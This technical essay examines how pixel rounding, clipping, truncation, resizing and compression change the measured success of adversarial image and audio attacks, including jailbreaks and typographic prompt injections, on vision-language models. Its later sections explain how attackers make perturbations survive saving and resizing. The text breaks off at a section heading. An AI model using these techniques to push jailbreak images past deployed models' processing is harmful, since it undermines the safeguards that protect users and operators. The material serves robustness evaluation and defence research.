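# How pixel rounding, resizing and compression change the measured success of image and audio attacks on multimodal models

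## From an optimized array to what the model sees

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or video along with text. An adversarial attack on such a model is an input altered to make the model give an output its operator does not want, such as an answer to a harmful request, a false description of a picture or a click on the wrong button. Many of these attacks use numerical optimization, in which the attacker treats the image or recording as an array of numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the output changes. But a deployed model receives a file, and software rounds, resizes and rescales its contents, and often compresses them, before the model's first layer runs. Each operation changes the numbers the attacker chose. The reported success rate therefore depends on the processing as well as the attack, so two groups can get different results from the same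 method.

### How an attacker optimizes an input

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes for the open model LLaVA-OneVision. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors that represent its content. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model expects, and the language model processes them together with the prompt text. All three parts are differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute a gradient, which gives how much a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower a chosen loss. The loss measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants.

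Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, use the gradient in this direct way. They start from an ordinary image x₀, add a trainable array δ of the same shape, and push the gradient back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to find the δ that makes a compliant answer y to a question q most likely:

minimize L(y | q, x₀ + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

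The array δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Rahmatullaev and colleagues ask the model a set of harmful questions and define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of answers that a separate judge model labels unsafe. For attacks meant to cause something else, such as a wrong click or a false alarm, ASR measures how often that happens. Audio attacks use the same method but change the samples of a waveform instead of pixels.

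An attacker who has the model's weights has white-box access. One who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. A black-box attacker must estimate from the output scores how to change the input, work from the final labels alone, or optimize the perturbation on a different model and hope that it carries over. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. But an attacker can have all the weights of an open model without knowing how inputs are processed before they reach it, such as how a particular website shrinks uploads.

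### One pixel on its way to the encoder

Suppose one colour value in the clean image is 128. The attacker's code stores it as a floating-point number, 128/255 or about 0.502, and the optimizer changes it to 0.530, which is within a budget of 8/255. To save the image, the code multiplies by 255, gets 135.15, and writes 135, which leaves a rounding error of 0.15 of a level.

PNG compression is lossless, so a PNG file returns the value as 135. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, so the decoder may return 133 or 137. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of perturbations that people add to their own pictures for protection, points out that a platform may well compress the picture again after upload, before any recognition model runs.

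The file then reaches the model's processor. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, documentation for a widely used library of open models, this code resizes or crops the image and rescales and normalizes its values so that the input looks like the images the model was trained on. Each model comes with a configuration file that contains the settings. These settings don't fully determine the result, because the library has more than one backend for the same operations; torchvision is the default, according to Hugging Face's *Image Processor*. Some processors also cut a large image into tiles. If the processor halves the image by averaging, the value 135 is blended with its neighbours, but if it keeps only every other pixel, the 135 may be lost.

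The last step before the encoder is normalization, which subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a standard deviation σ. This loses almost no information, but it changes the units of the attack budget ε. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of models that read financial charts, therefore defines ε on raw pixel values and divides it by σ when the attack runs on normalized values. With σ = 0.25, a pixel budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255 in normalized units. Applying 8/255 directly to the normalized array would allow a change of only 2 levels per pixel, a quarter of what the reader probably assumes.

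Audio goes through similar steps. Software converts the floating-point samples to integers and may also pass them through a codec and change the sample rate. A feature extractor, as Hugging Face's *Preprocess* calls it, then computes the audio model's input features from the waveform.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) write the system as f(t(x)), where x is what the attacker sends, t is the whole chain of processing, and f is the model from its encoder onwards. An attack optimized on f alone has only been shown to work on f.

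The difference matters because t maps many different inputs to the same output. Rounding turns every value between 134.5 and 135.5 into 135. A centre crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels removes about 23% of the image, including any changes the attacker made there. If t(x₀ + δ) equals t(x₀), the model receives the clean input, and the attack fails however fragile f may be. More often, t removes part of δ and distorts the rest. It can also help the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues describe earlier image-scaling attacks, in which a large picture becomes a visibly different one when the system shrinks it.

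They measured the effect of ignoring t using black-box attacks on an image classifier, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Without a preprocessor, a standard attack needed an average perturbation of 3.7 (the Euclidean length of δ). Adding a single preprocessor, such as a resize or a compression step, raised the average to as much as 28.5. Neither more iterations nor careful tuning closed the gap, but attacks that took t into account did. The standard attack did worse because it used queries to test changes that t erases. Gradient attacks on multimodal models that ignore t also lose effectiveness because t erases changes, but there is no reason to expect the same more than sevenfold increase for them.

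### Three places to measure success

A researcher can run three different experiments with the optimized array: feed it straight to the encoder, save it as a file and reload it through the model's own processor, or send the file through a deployed service.

In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested defences on the perturbed arrays instead of saved image files. They had seen that saving perturbed images and loading them again made image classifiers noticeably more accurate, even with PNG files and no visible change. They were not sure why, and they skipped the saving step so that they could compare defences on equal terms. This is defensible for comparing defences, but the measured attack success is likely to be higher than an attacker could achieve with a file.

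Measurements on saved files are just as easy to find. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues attack the confidence score that a model attaches to its answer. They store every perturbed image in 8 bits and generate the answer again from the final image. Rounding erased the optimized change in 7,042 of 120,000 cases. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), an attack on agents that operate a computer, reports all its results on 8-bit PNG files. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025), which perturbs photographs to prevent models from working out where they were taken, reports its main results after JPEG compression at quality 95. Reporting that an image was saved is therefore incomplete without the file format.

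Results from a deployed service are closest to what a real attacker would get, but they are the hardest to interpret. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) notes that one earlier method for optimizing images did not work against leading models accessed through an interface. In that comparison, f was a different model and t included whatever undocumented steps the service applies, so researchers cannot tell from the failure which change caused it.

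Measurements so far do not provide a standard discount for papers that omit where in the pipeline they measured ASR. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), an optimized image attack on the model Qwen-VL has an ASR of 92.0% on unprocessed inputs but a low ASR after JPEG compression or blur, although mild random noise leaves it fairly high. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) perturbs harmless images until a safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, flags them as unsafe. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowers that attack's ASR only from 78.4% to 71.2%. The attacks and the models differ, so compression alone does not explain the contrast. If a paper reports an ASR of 90% without the measurement point, readers can't tell whether compression would largely defeat the attack or only slightly weaken it, however carefully the paper handles the model, dataset and judge.

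### Clean baseline and retained effect

Processing can lower accuracy on clean images too. *MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that locate buttons on a screen, applies the same JPEG compression to clean and perturbed screenshots. Without any attack, compression lowers the accuracy of one model, OS-Atlas, from 84.20% to 79.25%, but barely changes that of another, UGround (88.29% to 87.50%). Anyone who compared compressed attacks with uncompressed clean images would wrongly attribute about five points of OS-Atlas's accuracy loss to the attack.

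The remedy is to compare against a clean baseline, which is the ASR of the unperturbed input after the same processing. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) asks readers to make this comparison. After its attack, detectors of AI-generated pictures catch 32.16% of the fakes when the images are then JPEG-compressed and 13.91% when they are enlarged to twice the size. These figures alone don't show that enlargement helps the attack, because the detectors may also miss more unattacked fakes at that size.

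A single figure for how much of an attack survives a processing step follows from the same idea. Write A for the ASR and B for the clean baseline:

retained effect = (A after − B after) / (A before − B before)

In a made-up example, an attack has an ASR of 62% before compression, and the clean images give the same output 2% of the time, so the attack adds 60 points. After compression the ASR is 32% and the clean baseline has risen to 8%, so the attack adds 24 points. The retained effect is 24/60, or 0.40. Dividing 32 by 62 would have given 0.52 and overstated the retained effect. A value of 1 means that the step did not reduce the attack's effect, and a value of 0 means that the perturbed input now gives the output no more often than the clean one. When the first gain is only a few points, the ratio varies widely from trial to trial, and the four underlying rates are more useful.

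Calculating the retained effect from published numbers usually requires an assumption. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) measures how many points a perturbed figure adds to the score a model gives a scientific paper. One of its attacks adds 12.19 points without processing, 10.84 after resizing, 9.97 after JPEG compression and 8.91 after both. These are gains over the clean figure, so the retained effect after both steps is 8.91/12.19, or about 0.73, assuming that resizing and compressing the clean figures doesn't change the model's scores.

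The choice of baseline also matters. Rahmatullaev and colleagues obtained their reference rates from the questions alone, with no image. The rates were 1.9%, 2.9% and 3.4% for three models and 18.5% for the fourth, LLaVA. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, found that harmful questions rarely succeed on most of their models, with or without a harmless, unrelated image, so leaving out the image may often make little difference. There are exceptions, though, and running the clean image through the pipeline takes little extra work.

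### Readable text is a different kind of attack

The perturbations so far have been faint patterns whose effect depends on exact pixel values. An attacker can also write words into the picture, which researchers call a typographic attack. Black letters on a white page differ from their background by up to 255 levels, whereas a typical perturbation budget allows a change of 8. Rounding will not remove the letters, but they must stay legible to work.

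The measurements fit that account. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as images and sent them to four models, three of them through a commercial interface with its guardrails switched off. With letters 6 pixels in size, the attack success rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o and 15.0% for Mistral-Large-3. The rate rose steeply up to 10 or 12 pixels, then levelled off. Mistral's rate barely changed from 74.5% when the images had random noise (74.4%) or moderate blur (73.5%), but heavy blur cut it to 26.7%.

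Processing can appear to strengthen a typographic attack. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) overlaid misleading text on real and generated pictures and asked models to classify them as real or fake. JPEG compression and downsampling raised the attack success rate (ASR). The test images were ones that both models classified correctly when clean, so the baseline error rate before processing was zero, but after processing the models also misclassified some clean images. Lee and colleagues therefore attributed the rise to weaker visual evidence and not to the text alone. In a second control, an overlay of random words changed 21.46% of one detector's correct "fake" verdicts to "real", compared with 77.45% for an overlay that dictated the answer, so some of the effect of a typographic attack comes from the presence of any text.

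Reducing the resolution is the step most likely to stop attacks that use readable text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents that a model receives as page images. Widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised the rate at which the model followed the instructions by more than 25 percentage points, as did enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels. The lowest-resolution pages protected the model best, but they also lowered its score on ordinary questions about the documents from 48.72 to 42.21.

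## Rounding to 8-bit pixel values

Rounding an optimized array to whole levels moves each value by at most half a level. No viewer would notice this, but several well-known attack methods make even smaller changes. Reported losses from rounding range from none to almost all of the attack's effect, depending mostly on how large the perturbation is at each value and whether the optimizer used only whole levels.

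### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose the clean image came from an 8-bit file, so that every clean value x₀ is a whole number, and measure the perturbation δ in levels. Adding a whole number doesn't change how a fraction rounds, so

round(x₀ + δ) = x₀ + round(δ).

Rounding the perturbed image is therefore the same as rounding the perturbation. A change of 0.4 levels rounds to 0, and the saved pixel has exactly its clean value. A change of 1.3 becomes 1, and a change of 1.7 becomes 2. Write e for the rounding error, round(δ) − δ, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If all fractional parts are equally likely, e has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289 levels. (JPEG rounds frequency coefficients as well, and audio files usually round samples to a much finer 16-bit scale; later sections cover both.)

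An attacker's code may shrink a photo in floating point and then perturb the result, so the clean image can contain values between whole levels. If a clean value is 128.45, adding 0.1 moves the rounded value from 128 to 129. Across many such pixels, a change of 0.1 moves about a tenth of them by a full level and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change is still about 0.1. Rounding removes small changes completely only when the clean image was already on whole levels.

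The effect on the attack follows from the gradient. Let L be the loss that the attacker minimizes and g its gradient at the perturbed image. For small errors,

L(x₀ + δ + e) ≈ L(x₀ + δ) + g·e,

where g·e multiplies each gradient entry by the rounding error at that value and adds up the products. If the errors have nothing to do with the gradient, most of the products cancel, and the typical change in the loss is 0.289 times the L2 norm (the Euclidean length) of g. Below half a level, though, the error is exactly −δ. The first-order term is then −g·δ, which takes back the whole improvement that the perturbation had made, as long as the gradient is roughly constant between the clean and the perturbed image.

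### Small and large perturbations

A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 338,688 values. Papers usually give L2 norms for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.5/√338,688, which is about 0.00086, or 0.22 of an 8-bit level. All of these changes round to zero, so the saved image is identical to the clean one.

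A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 at every value has an L2 norm of about 18.3. The rounding error has a norm of about 0.66, less than 4% of that. If the optimized values fall at arbitrary points between 8-bit levels, rounding shifts each one slightly and leaves the pattern almost intact.

The number of pixels matters because the same L2 norm is spread over more values in a larger image:

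| Image | Values | Change per value at an L2 norm of 0.5 | L2 norm at which an even change reaches half a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 4.6 levels | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (large photos) at 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 0.25 levels | 1.02 |
| 336 × 336, colour | 338,688 | 0.22 levels | 1.14 |

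Real perturbations are uneven, so some pixel changes in a large photo will exceed half a level even when the average change does not. Still, a researcher who tests rounding on MNIST will see very little of the problem.

### Which attacks stay on whole levels

Many attacks move every pixel value up or down by a fixed step, using only the sign of the gradient. If the starting image, step and budget are all whole levels, rounding changes nothing, and the saved file contains exactly the array that the optimizer produced. For example, a value that starts at 128, with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, can only be 120, 122, 124 and so on up to 136. Clipping at the edge of the budget, or at 0 and 255, also leaves a whole number.

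These conditions are easy to break by accident. Some implementations start from a random point inside the budget, which may not fall on whole pixel levels. A step of one tenth of 8/255 is 0.8 levels. A budget written as 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and rounding a change of 7.65 up to 8 takes the pixel outside the stated budget. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, with its default budget of 0.3, or 76.5 levels. Rounding lowered its success rate on MNIST only from 98.61% to 98.58%. With a budget of 76/255, rounding did not lower the success rate.

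Rounding is a bigger problem for attacks that look for the smallest possible change. The best known is in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). It replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts w freely. The loss is the squared size of the perturbation plus a term that reaches its minimum once the classifier gives the target label. The optimizer, Adam, scales each step using running averages of past gradients, so neither the steps nor the resulting pixel values fall on whole 8-bit levels.

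A more serious problem is that the attack is designed to shrink the perturbation. In a large photo, this can make many of the pixel changes smaller than half a level, which rounding would erase. The attack also leaves the image barely across the classifier's decision boundary, because Carlini and Wagner set the required confidence margin to zero. A rounding error in a random direction would move about half of such images back across the boundary, and an error that erases the perturbation would move nearly all of them back.

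### Clipping and truncation

Carlini and Wagner chose the tanh variable to avoid problems with clipping. Clipping after every step can disturb optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps, since the next step starts from a value the optimizer did not produce. Clipping inside the loss creates flat regions, where a value far beyond the limit has zero gradient and so the optimizer has no gradient to bring it back.

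Clipping adds no rounding error, because 0 and 255 are whole levels, but it removes any part of the perturbation that falls outside that range. On a blank white page, it removes every upward change. If half of the changes in a full 8/255 perturbation were upward, its norm on a white 336 × 336 page would fall from 18.3 to 12.9. Screenshots and scanned documents are mostly white, so an attack on them that clips only at the end can lose much of its perturbation to clipping rather than rounding. Without clipping, some software wraps 260 round to 4 and stores a nearly black value.

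Truncation drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest whole number, so 135.9 becomes 135. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) note in *Walking on the Edge* that papers that converted their results to integers at the end typically truncated them. The errors then range from −1 to 0, which darkens the image by half a level on average. Their norm is about 1.32 for the 336 × 336 image, twice that of rounding errors.

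Truncation can also strengthen a small perturbation. If the even change of 0.22 levels raises half of the values and lowers the other half, truncation removes the upward changes but enlarges the downward ones to a full level. For example, 128 − 0.22 is 127.78, which is stored as 127. The saved perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.61 instead of 0.5. To first order, and if the gradient is about equally large on both halves, it lowers the attacker's loss 2.3 times as much as the original perturbation. A researcher could easily conclude that a tiny perturbation still works after saving, when the saved perturbation is more than three times as large as the optimized one.

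Truncation can alter an attack image even if its pixel values are all whole numbers. Reversing the model's normalization in floating-point arithmetic can turn 135 into 134.99999, which truncation then stores as 134. Rounding to the nearest integer would restore 135.

### How much success does rounding cost?

Carlini and Wagner expected that rounding would "slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example", and wrote that this effect could not be ignored for changes as small as theirs. They computed each attack using fractional pixel values, then rounded them to the nearest level. If the attack no longer worked after rounding, they repaired it with a search that changed one pixel value at a time by whole levels. This search never failed in their tests. They counted success only on rounded images.

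Bu and colleagues concluded three years later that the problem was far more serious. They first reviewed 35 published methods, of which 34 searched over fractional values and 29 did not account for rounding. They then ran 20 tools with default settings and measured success before and after rounding. For the photo experiments, they used 100 ImageNet pictures, one from each of 100 classes, that four standard classifiers labelled correctly. The clean baseline should therefore be close to zero, so the retained effect is roughly the success rate after rounding divided by the rate before.

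| Attack on ImageNet photos | How it works | ASR before | ASR after | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | repeated sign steps of whole levels | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| GenAttack | genetic search | 100% | 91% | 0.91 |
| L-BFGS | smallest change, using gradients | 100% | 77% | 0.77 |
| NES-PGD | gradient estimated from output scores | 100% | 53% | 0.53 |
| DBA | walks towards the clean image using labels only | 100% | 28% | 0.28 |
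| DeepFool | shortest route to the decision boundary | 100% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Bandits | gradient estimated from output scores | 94% | 11% | 0.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | smallest change, using gradients | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| ZOO | gradient estimated from output scores | 58% | 6% | 0.10 |

Of the 20 tools, 14 lost some success, and eight of those lost more than half. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack lost more than a random error at the decision boundary would explain, since that would undo the attack on only about half of the images. Their losses fit better with rounding erasing much of the perturbation.

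The tools attacked different classifiers, and Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair. With 100 images, a rate of 10% is also only ten images. But each tool's rates before and after rounding were measured on the same images and the same model, and a drop from 100% to 10% is far larger than chance could produce.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from differences in procedure. Carlini and Wagner's success rates include the repair search, whereas the 10% comes from running the released tool without it. When Bu and colleagues tested a version with the search, which they got from Carlini, many more MNIST images survived rounding, with no increase in distortion. According to Bu and colleagues, the expectation of slight degradation also came from MNIST. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions on those digits, even the smallest average L2 norms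 were about 1.9, or nearly 18 levels per value if spread evenly, and rounding has little effect on a perturbation that large. On large photos, Carlini and Wagner's warning that the effect can't be ignored was more accurate.

An attack's name is a poor guide to whether it will survive rounding, because implementations can differ. Bu and colleagues reran BIM using Foolbox, a popular toolkit, which by default added a final search between the clean and perturbed images for the point where the label changes. That search ends on fractional pixel values next to the boundary. With the other input parameters unchanged, the loss caused by rounding rose from 0% to 90%.

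Tuning the existing tools did not help much. For nine of the affected attacks, Bu and colleagues tried fixed step sizes, larger perturbations or a higher confidence margin, depending on which settings each tool offered. Three of the nine retained more success, at the price of more visible changes or more queries. (An attack that works through queries has the further problem that a service may round every image it sends, which the section on deployed services takes up.)

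Bu and colleagues also found several GitHub bug reports from users who could not understand why their perturbed images stopped working after saving. Rounding may also account for the unexplained gain in accuracy that Zhang, Yao and colleagues saw after saving to PNG, since PNG is lossless and the most obvious change it makes is converting the array to whole levels.

Perturbations limited to whole levels can still be small. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier give wrong labels by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which shifts the value by at most one level. Bu and colleagues' search, which considers only whole levels, succeeded on close to 100% of images.

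### Rounding during the optimization

An attacker can also round after every step, so that later steps correct the damage. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by running their own minimal-distortion attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures in three versions. All three had a success rate of 100%, and the cost of rounding appeared in the size of the perturbation:

| When the attack rounds | Mean L2 norm, 20 gradient computations | Mean L2 norm, 100 gradient computations |
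|---|---|---|
| once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| after every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| after every step, with step lengths adjusted for rounding | 0.35 | 0.28 |

When the attack rounded only at the end, five times as much computation brought almost no benefit, presumably because the rounding changed the pixels far more than the refinements did. When the attack rounded at every step, the extra computation reduced the perturbation by about a fifth. Rounding can cancel a very short step entirely, so the third version enforces a minimum step length.

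Every changed value moves by at least one level, so an image with a perturbation norm of 0.28 can have at most about 5,100 changed values out of 268,203, or 1.9%. Spreading the same norm evenly would have changed each value by only 0.14 levels, which rounding would have erased, so the attack instead changes the few values where a whole level has the most effect.

Zhang and colleagues then compared six attacks by their distortion after rounding. With 100 gradient computations and an L2 limit of 1 on ImageNet, the two attacks that round inside the loop succeeded on 97% and 100% of images, while the others succeeded on none. The attacks differ in more than their rounding, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding as the three-version test does. The gap was narrower on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, as expected from the arithmetic on image size.

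In this comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of ImageNet pictures, with a mean perturbation norm of 1.70 after rounding, which appears to conflict with the 10% success rate that Bu and colleagues measured on the same type of network. Zhang and colleagues allowed the attack only 100 gradient computations, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used up to 10,000 steps for each of 20 settings. Stopping early probably left a larger perturbation that was more likely to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success, while Bu and colleagues required a particular label. The 100% may also have been measured before rounding. The paper defines a successful example as a rounded image, but its evaluation protocol specifies rounding for the distortion and does not say whether the success of attacks like this one was checked again afterwards.

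If the array already exists, the attacker can still choose whether to round each fractional value up or down. One version of *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to pick the direction that helps the attack. A second version moves values by a full level and keeps the changes with the best attribution scores, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the model's output. Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on two datasets, ten models and fourteen attack methods, and concluded that they preserve attacks better than rounding to the nearest level, truncating or always rounding up.

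This should work because, to first order, ordinary rounding errors push the loss in both directions and largely cancel, whereas errors chosen using the gradient all push it the same way. But the perturbation can also grow. In the 336 × 336 example, if every change of 0.22 levels were rounded away from zero to a full level, the L2 norm would rise from 0.5 to about 2.3. Part of any gain in success may come from this extra distortion, so a fair comparison with ordinary rounding has to match the size of the final perturbations.

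PNG can store 16 bits per colour value, and TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractions, as Zhu and colleagues point out. These formats could in principle avoid the rounding, but common image-loading code converts pictures to 8 bits per colour before a model's processor handles them, so the extra precision would often be lost.

### Attacks on multimodal models

Most of these measurements concern image classifiers, where success depends on a single label. A vision-language model generates a sequence of words, and each word depends on the ones before it. Rahmatullaev and colleagues attacked such models using a tanh function and an Adam-type optimizer. They found that the generated text was highly sensitive to minor changes in the optimized image, and that saving the image in 8 bits and reloading it could break the attack.

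This is a little surprising, because their limit on the change to each value was between 0.1 and 0.5, and even 0.1 is more than 12 levels whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. By the earlier estimate, rounding should barely alter a perturbation anywhere near that limit. The perturbation's norm evidently isn't enough to predict whether an attack will still work after rounding, probably because of the shape of the loss around the optimized image.

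At a minimum of the loss the gradient is close to zero, so g·e is small too. The next term in the expansion then matters. For independent errors with variance σ², it raises the loss on average by

(σ²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each pixel value).

When rounding error is measured in pixel levels, σ² is 1/12, so the average increase is that sum divided by 24. Squaring makes all the errors positive, so they do not cancel as they do in the first-order term. If an optimizer fits the image too precisely, the image can end up in a narrow dip where the loss curves upwards in very many of the 338,688 directions, and half a level of error is then enough to move it out.

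Rahmatullaev and colleagues responded by adding small random noise to the image at every optimization step. At each step, they matched the noise's standard deviation to that of the difference between the optimized array and its saved version. They also clipped the pixel values to keep them valid after conversion to integers. The average loss under such noise includes the same curvature term, so minimizing it favours wide, flat regions where rounding does little harm. But the noise is independent of the perturbation, so it cannot reproduce how rounding erases changes smaller than half a level. The method suits large perturbations that are sensitive to small errors, and would do little for a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 in a large photo.

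The paper does not compare attacks optimized with and without the noise, so how much the noise helps is unknown. It also does not report whether the final success rates, which reach 93.4% on one model, were measured on images that had been saved and reloaded. The method is plausible and there was a practical reason to use it, but those rates do not show that it works.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues provide a more direct count, in which rounding erased the optimized change in 5.9% of cases, far below the 90% loss for the Carlini–Wagner attack on classifiers. Large losses are therefore not inevitable on vision-language models, but this attack targeted confidence scores, and the figure may not carry over to attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence.

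Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, reused the noise method in a longer pipeline. They first optimized an abstract image to make several open models produce a chosen phrase, adding the noise during optimization. An existing neural network then converted that image into a new perturbation of at most 16/255. They added this perturbation to ordinary photos and screenshots and saved the results as PNG files. The noise therefore protected only the intermediate image, because the perturbation in the final files came from a network that had not been trained with this noise. Liu and Lao did not test the effect of the noise separately either.

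Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the perturbed picture. By a text-similarity measure, 66.4% of the answers had changed. Content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in only 50 answers (0.756%), and the phrase itself, verbatim or nearly so, in two (0.030%). A third of the pairs came from one model, BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, while nearly all the answers from the other three models did. Liu and Lao consider whether BLIP-2's architecture filters out the perturbation, but they also report that it repeated the question for clean and perturbed pictures alike, so its score is weak evidence of resistance.

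Rounding probably doesn't explain the missing phrases. The images' reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 25.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 14 levels per pixel value, nearly 50 times the rounding error. Liu and Lao mainly blame the conversion network, which seems to preserve a phrase's general topic but lose its exact words. For example, an image optimized for "card number" led one model to describe an "account number" on a shipping bill.

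## Resizing, cropping and tiling

Rounding changes each pixel value separately, whereas resizing mixes neighbouring values. Whether a perturbation survives resizing therefore depends on its pattern as much as its strength. A fine pattern that uses the whole budget of 8/255 can vanish, while a coarse one of the same strength can pass almost unchanged. Resizing can also reveal content that nobody could see in the original file.

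### Resizing as a linear map

A resize computes each new pixel value as a weighted sum of old ones. The weights depend on the method and the two image sizes, and they are the same for every picture. If x is the list of all pixel values, the resize multiplies x by a fixed matrix M, and

M(x₀ + δ) = Mx₀ + Mδ.

The model receives the resized clean image plus the resized perturbation. Any part of δ that M sends to zero has no effect on the model, however large it is in the file. (Software usually rounds and clips the result, which makes the equation slightly inexact.)

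Whenever M shrinks the image, many perturbations to the file have no effect on the model's input. Halving the width and height of a 672 × 672 image leaves a quarter of the values, so at least three quarters of the independent ways to change the file have no effect on it.

Cropping fits the same description, with a weight of 1 for each pixel inside the crop and 0 for each pixel outside it. Tiling splits the pixels into separate arrays without losing any, but a processor usually resizes the image first so that the tiles fit.

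When software halves the width of a row of pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs, the perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 becomes 0, 0, and the model receives the clean row. The perturbation +8, +8, −8, −8 becomes +8, −8 and keeps its full strength. If the second pattern shifts by one pixel, to +8, −8, −8, +8, both pairs cancel. Cropping one column from the left edge before the resize would cause this shift.

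A perturbation with random signs falls between these extremes. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels reduces random changes of ±8 levels to typically 4 levels, and averaging blocks of 4 × 4 reduces them to about 2. These figures are only a rough guide because optimized perturbations aren't random.

### How the common methods differ

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one. Area resizing averages all the old pixels that a new one covers. Bilinear resizing gives closer pixels more weight. Bicubic resizing does too, but its weights follow a smoother curve that goes slightly negative for the more distant pixels, which sharpens edges.

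Bilinear and bicubic resizing can be done with or without antialiasing. Antialiasing widens the weighting curve in proportion to the shrink factor, so that every original pixel contributes. Without antialiasing, the curve keeps a fixed width, and bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from at most two original pixels along each axis. When it shrinks an image by a factor of exactly three, it uses only every third pixel along each axis and ignores the rest.

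The table below gives the results for the row of pixels above, calculated from the standard weights and assuming that each pattern repeats along the row:

| Method, halving the row | +8, −8, +8, −8 | +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, −8, −8, +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, copying the first of each pair | +8, +8 | +8, −8 | +8, −8 |
| Area, or bilinear without antialiasing | 0, 0 | +8, −8 | 0, 0 |
| Bilinear with antialiasing | 0, 0 | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
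| Bicubic without antialiasing | 0, 0 | +11, −11 | 0, 0 |
| Bicubic with antialiasing | 0, 0 | +5.5, −5.5 | 0, 0 |

When an attack makes alternate pixels in a row 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker, nearest-neighbour resizing to half the width keeps only one pixel from each pair. The whole row becomes 8 levels brighter if the library copies the first pixel, or 8 levels darker if it copies the second. This is an example of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the smaller image reappears as a coarser one. PyTorch, which most attack code uses, offers both conventions as separate settings.

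Bicubic resizing without antialiasing enlarges the second pattern from 8 levels to 11, so the change that reaches the model can exceed the budget that the attacker respected in the file. (The 11 assumes the coefficients that OpenCV and PyTorch use; another common choice gives 10.)

The last two rows of the table show a likely source of error in attack code. A gradient attack needs a differentiable resize, and PyTorch's standard function for this leaves antialiasing off by default. If the model's processor uses antialiased bicubic resizing, the second pattern reaches the model at half the strength the attacker's code calculated.

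Patterns that cancel exactly when an image is resized are easy to find by calculation but rare in ordinary photos. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) searched for pairs of different files that the processors of vision-language models turn into identical arrays. One pattern it used is (1, −3, 3, −1). Antialiased bilinear resizing at half size has the weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the weighted sum is (1 − 9 + 9 − 1)/8 = 0, and the pattern also cancels in the neighbouring output pixels. It vanished bit for bit under both bilinear and bicubic resizing in Pillow and torchvision, the two image libraries available to the processors in that study.

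The pattern is hard to use on natural images. It needs a whole-number shrink factor, and none of the study's 200 benchmark images had a suitable size. It also needs room to raise or lower the value of every affected pixel without leaving the range from 0 to 255. Even on images brought to 896 × 896 pixels so that the processor would halve them, a solid band of the pattern across the picture produced no exact match. Resizing is therefore likely to weaken and distort a perturbation, and only occasionally to erase it.

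### One photo, three kinds of processor

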